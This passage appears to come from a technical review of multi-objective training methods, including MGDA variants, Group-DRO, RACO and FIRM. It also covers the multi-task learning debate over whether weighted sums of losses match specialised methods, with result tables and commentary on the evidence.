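Group-DRO shifts weight towards the objective with the highest loss, regardless of the gradients' directions. If two losses start with equal weights and stay at 0.7 and 0.5 for 100 steps, their weights become 88% and 12%.

GPT-4o compared each model's answers with the UltraFeedback answer that had the highest total rating. The table shows the net win rate (the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses) averaged over the four qualities and for the lowest-scoring quality.

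| Method | Gemma, average | Gemma, lowest | Qwen, average | Qwen, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 9.7 | 4.7 | −54.7 | −61.4 |
| Pooled ratings | 9.7 | 4.7 | −52.1 | −58.8 |
| Equal-weight sum | 10.5 | 5.2 | −51.8 | −57.4 |
| Group-DRO | 10.5 | 5.3 | −51.6 | −57.7 |
| MGDA-Normalised | 9.7 | 4.7 | −50.8 | −56.8 |
| MGDA-Decoupled | 11.0 | 5.6 | −51.1 | −57.1 |

MGDA-Decoupled did better than the equal-weight sum on every quality in both models, but only by 0.3 to 1.4 points. Its lowest score was 0.4 points higher for Gemma and 0.3 points higher for Qwen. The paper tests whether each method's gain over the starting model is statistically significant, but it doesn't test the differences between methods. When GPT-4o judged overall quality, MGDA-Decoupled's gain of 2.3 points over the original Gemma was the only significant one. Group-DRO's gain of 1.5 points was not significant,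 so differences of 0.3 or 0.4 points are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

The lowest score is also an imperfect measure of neglect. Gemma's lowest score after MGDA-Decoupled was for honesty, where almost half of the comparisons were ties, which keeps the net win rate close to zero. The smallest gain over the starting model on any quality avoids this problem. For Gemma, this gain was 0.5 points with MGDA-Decoupled and 0.1 with the equal-weight sum. For Qwen, it was 1.5 points with MGDA-Decoupled, 0.7 with the equal-weight sum and 2.6 with MGDA-Normalised.

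These experiments provide little evidence about strong conflicts between objectives, because the four sets of pairs come from the same answers and qualities such as honesty and truthfulness overlap. DPO's pull towards the starting model also makes the gradients more alike. The paper suggests that its method would help more with opposed objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

The experiments also omit ordinary MGDA, so they do not isolate the effect of decoupling. Before training, every DPO loss equals log 2, or about 0.69, because the model has not yet changed. MGDA-Decoupled therefore starts by dividing all the gradients by the same number, which doesn't change the coefficients, so it begins as ordinary MGDA.

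### Letting users keep their weights

MGDA has no setting for a user who cares more about one objective than another. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, present a method called RACO that starts from the user's weights and corrects the weighted step:

1. Add up the gradients with the user's weights.
2. Find the correction that most helps whichever objective would improve least. Its length is a fraction c of the weighted step's length.
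3. Limit each objective's coefficient in the correction to its user weight, rescale the correction to its original length and add it to the weighted step.

The correction reduces the harm to an objective but does not always remove it. For example, with equal weights, the directions (4, 0) and (−1, 1) give a step of (1.5, 0.5), which makes the second objective worse by 1. If c is 0.4, the corrected step is about (1.05, 0.95), which makes the second objective worse by only about 0.1.

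The limit in the third step, which the paper calls clipping, prevents the correction from overriding the user's weights. Suppose the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the correction's coefficients are 0.3 and 0.7. Clipping changes the coefficients to 0.3 and 0.2, so the second objective's share of the correction falls from 70% to 40%. But if the correction comes entirely from the second objective, clipping has no effect, because rescaling restores the correction to its full length.

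Chen and colleagues prove that, with small enough steps, RACO can settle only where no small step would lower the user's weighted sum. In the example with one parameter, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 lead to θ = 0.1, as they do with an ordinary weighted sum. RACO therefore still has the weighted sum as its objective, and any advantage must come from the path the parameters take during training. That path matters because training usually ends before the model settles and because a large network has many possible stopping points.

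In the first experiment, Qwen3-4B and Llama3.1-8B were trained to summarise Reddit posts well and briefly. In 60% of the 92,858 training pairs, the better summary was the longer one. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, an ordinary weighted sum generally improved the objective with the larger weight at the expense of the other, while RACO improved both. Across five pairs of weights, RACO had the best trade-offs for both models. This test measured how strongly the models favoured the better or shorter of two existing summaries, not the summaries they wrote. In a separate test of written summaries, RACO also had better trade-offs between quality and faithfulness to the original post.

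The second task was to balance helpfulness and harmlessness in answers to risky requests. For each of four models, GPT-5.1 compared RACO's answers with those of two other methods, one of them the weighted sum. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, RACO won between 53% and 77% of the comparisons in each of the eight match-ups. With equal weights, it won more than half in only five match-ups. With a weight of 0.2 on helpfulness, some of its win rates were below 50%, the lowest about 43%. Chen and colleagues explain that at this last setting RACO was slightly less harmless but much more helpful, and that the judge prioritized harmlessness. A user who chose a weight of 0.8 on harmlessness might agree with the judge. The reported percentages are all multiples of 1/166, which suggests a test of about 166 prompts and a margin of error of nearly 8 points.

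Clipping helped most when the weights were very uneven and had little effect when they were nearly equal. RACO still needs some tuning, because the researchers had to choose c for each family of models, with values from 0.4 to 0.8.

*FIRM* (Nourzad, Roknilamouki and colleagues, 2026) finds that MGDA's weights can be unstable. For example, if two objectives have improvement directions of 1.00 and 1.01 along a single parameter, MGDA gives all the weight to the first. A little random noise can reverse the order and move all the weight to the second. FIRM adds a penalty for uneven weights, which stabilised training when several organisations trained a shared model on separate data. As the penalty grows, the method approaches the equal-weight sum. Users can make the penalty smaller for an objective they care about more.

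### The dispute in multi-task learning

Researchers had already argued about these methods in multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks and shares most of its parameters among them. Sener and Koltun claimed that a weighted sum makes sense only when tasks don't compete, which they thought rarely happens. They compared MGDA with an equal-weight sum and with a separate network for each task.

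| Test | Equal-weight sum | Separate networks | MGDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two overlapping digits, accuracy on left digit | 96.46% | 97.23% | 97.26% |
| Two overlapping digits, accuracy on right digit | 94.99% | 95.90% | 95.90% |
| 40 attributes of faces, average error | 9.62% | 8.77% | 8.25% |
| Street scenes, overlap with correct labels | 54.59% | 60.68% | 66.63% |

On the digits, a search over fixed weights found none that matched MGDA. The researchers did not search for weights on the 40 face attributes because there were too many combinations. Computing 40 separate gradients made training slow, at 430 hours. An approximation reduced this to 16 hours by using gradients with respect to the network's shared internal representation instead of its parameters.

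*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison on the same three kinds of image task and on simulated robot tasks. It gave the plain sum the standard protections against overfitting, such as stopping early and penalising large parameters. With these protections, none of the specialised methods, including MGDA, consistently did better than the sum. With 50 robot tasks, the sum took about 15 hours to train, while MGDA and two other methods took more than a week.

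Kurin and colleagues suggest that the specialised methods did well partly because they also reduce overfitting. MGDA, for example, can stop before it has minimised the sum of the training losses, which has a similar effect to stopping early. When they removed the protections against overfitting on the face data, the plain sum quickly brought every task's training loss close to its minimum. The tasks therefore hardly competed during training, so this test could not show how the sum treats objectives that conflict.

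Their measurements could also hide neglect of a task. For the digits and faces, they report average accuracy over the tasks, which can stay high even when accuracy on one task is low. For the street scenes, they could select a different version of the network for each measure, so the reported scores may not all come from the same version.

*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) examines which trade-offs a weighted sum can reach in networks with two linear layers, one shared and one specific to each task. If the shared layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, all tasks can reach their best results at once, and any positive weights achieve this. If it has fewer, the tasks must share limited capacity, and weighted sums in general miss some Pareto-optimal results, especially balanced ones.

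A case with three tasks and one shared unit shows how this happens. Suppose the tasks' ideal predictions are equally large and each pair has a correlation of −0.2. Each task's score is the share of its ideal prediction that the network captures. The network can reach (0.8, 0.2, 0.2), either of the other two orders of these scores, or (0.36, 0.36, 0.36). The balanced result is Pareto-optimal, but the three unequal results average (0.4, 0.4, 0.4). The balanced result therefore lies in a dent in the Pareto front, like the middle treasures in Deep Sea Treasure, and no choice of weights gives it the highest weighted sum.

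Hu, Xian and colleagues also report experiments on real data in which specialised methods found balanced solutions that weighted sums could not. Their result doesn't contradict the earlier defence of weighted sums, since a large network can have enough capacity for every task. But a larger language model doesn't remove the conflict when two objectives favour different answers to the same prompt. If the better of two summaries is also the longer one, quality and brevity require opposite changes to the model.

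Later work mostly supports weighted sums as a practical choice, but finding good weights remains a problem. *AutoScale* (2025) cites many large experiments in which weighted sums matched or beat specialised methods, and notes that searching for good weights requires several training runs. In *Revisit the Imbalance Optimization in Multi-task Learning* (2025), a method that set the weights automatically from gradient sizes did about as well as a search over fixed weights, and its average weights were very similar to those the search found. *AHA* (2025) cites this kind of evidence to justify a fixed weighted sum for its system, which detects highlights as they happen.

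The weights may sometimes matter less than either side assumed. *Flatness and Gradient Alignment Are Both Necessary* (2026) mentions in an overview that even drawing random weights at every step can work surprisingly well. It also describes FAMO, a method that lowers all the losses at about the same relative rate and takes no more computing time per step than a plain average. This removes the objection about computing time, but lowering the losses at the same rate doesn't guarantee equal results.
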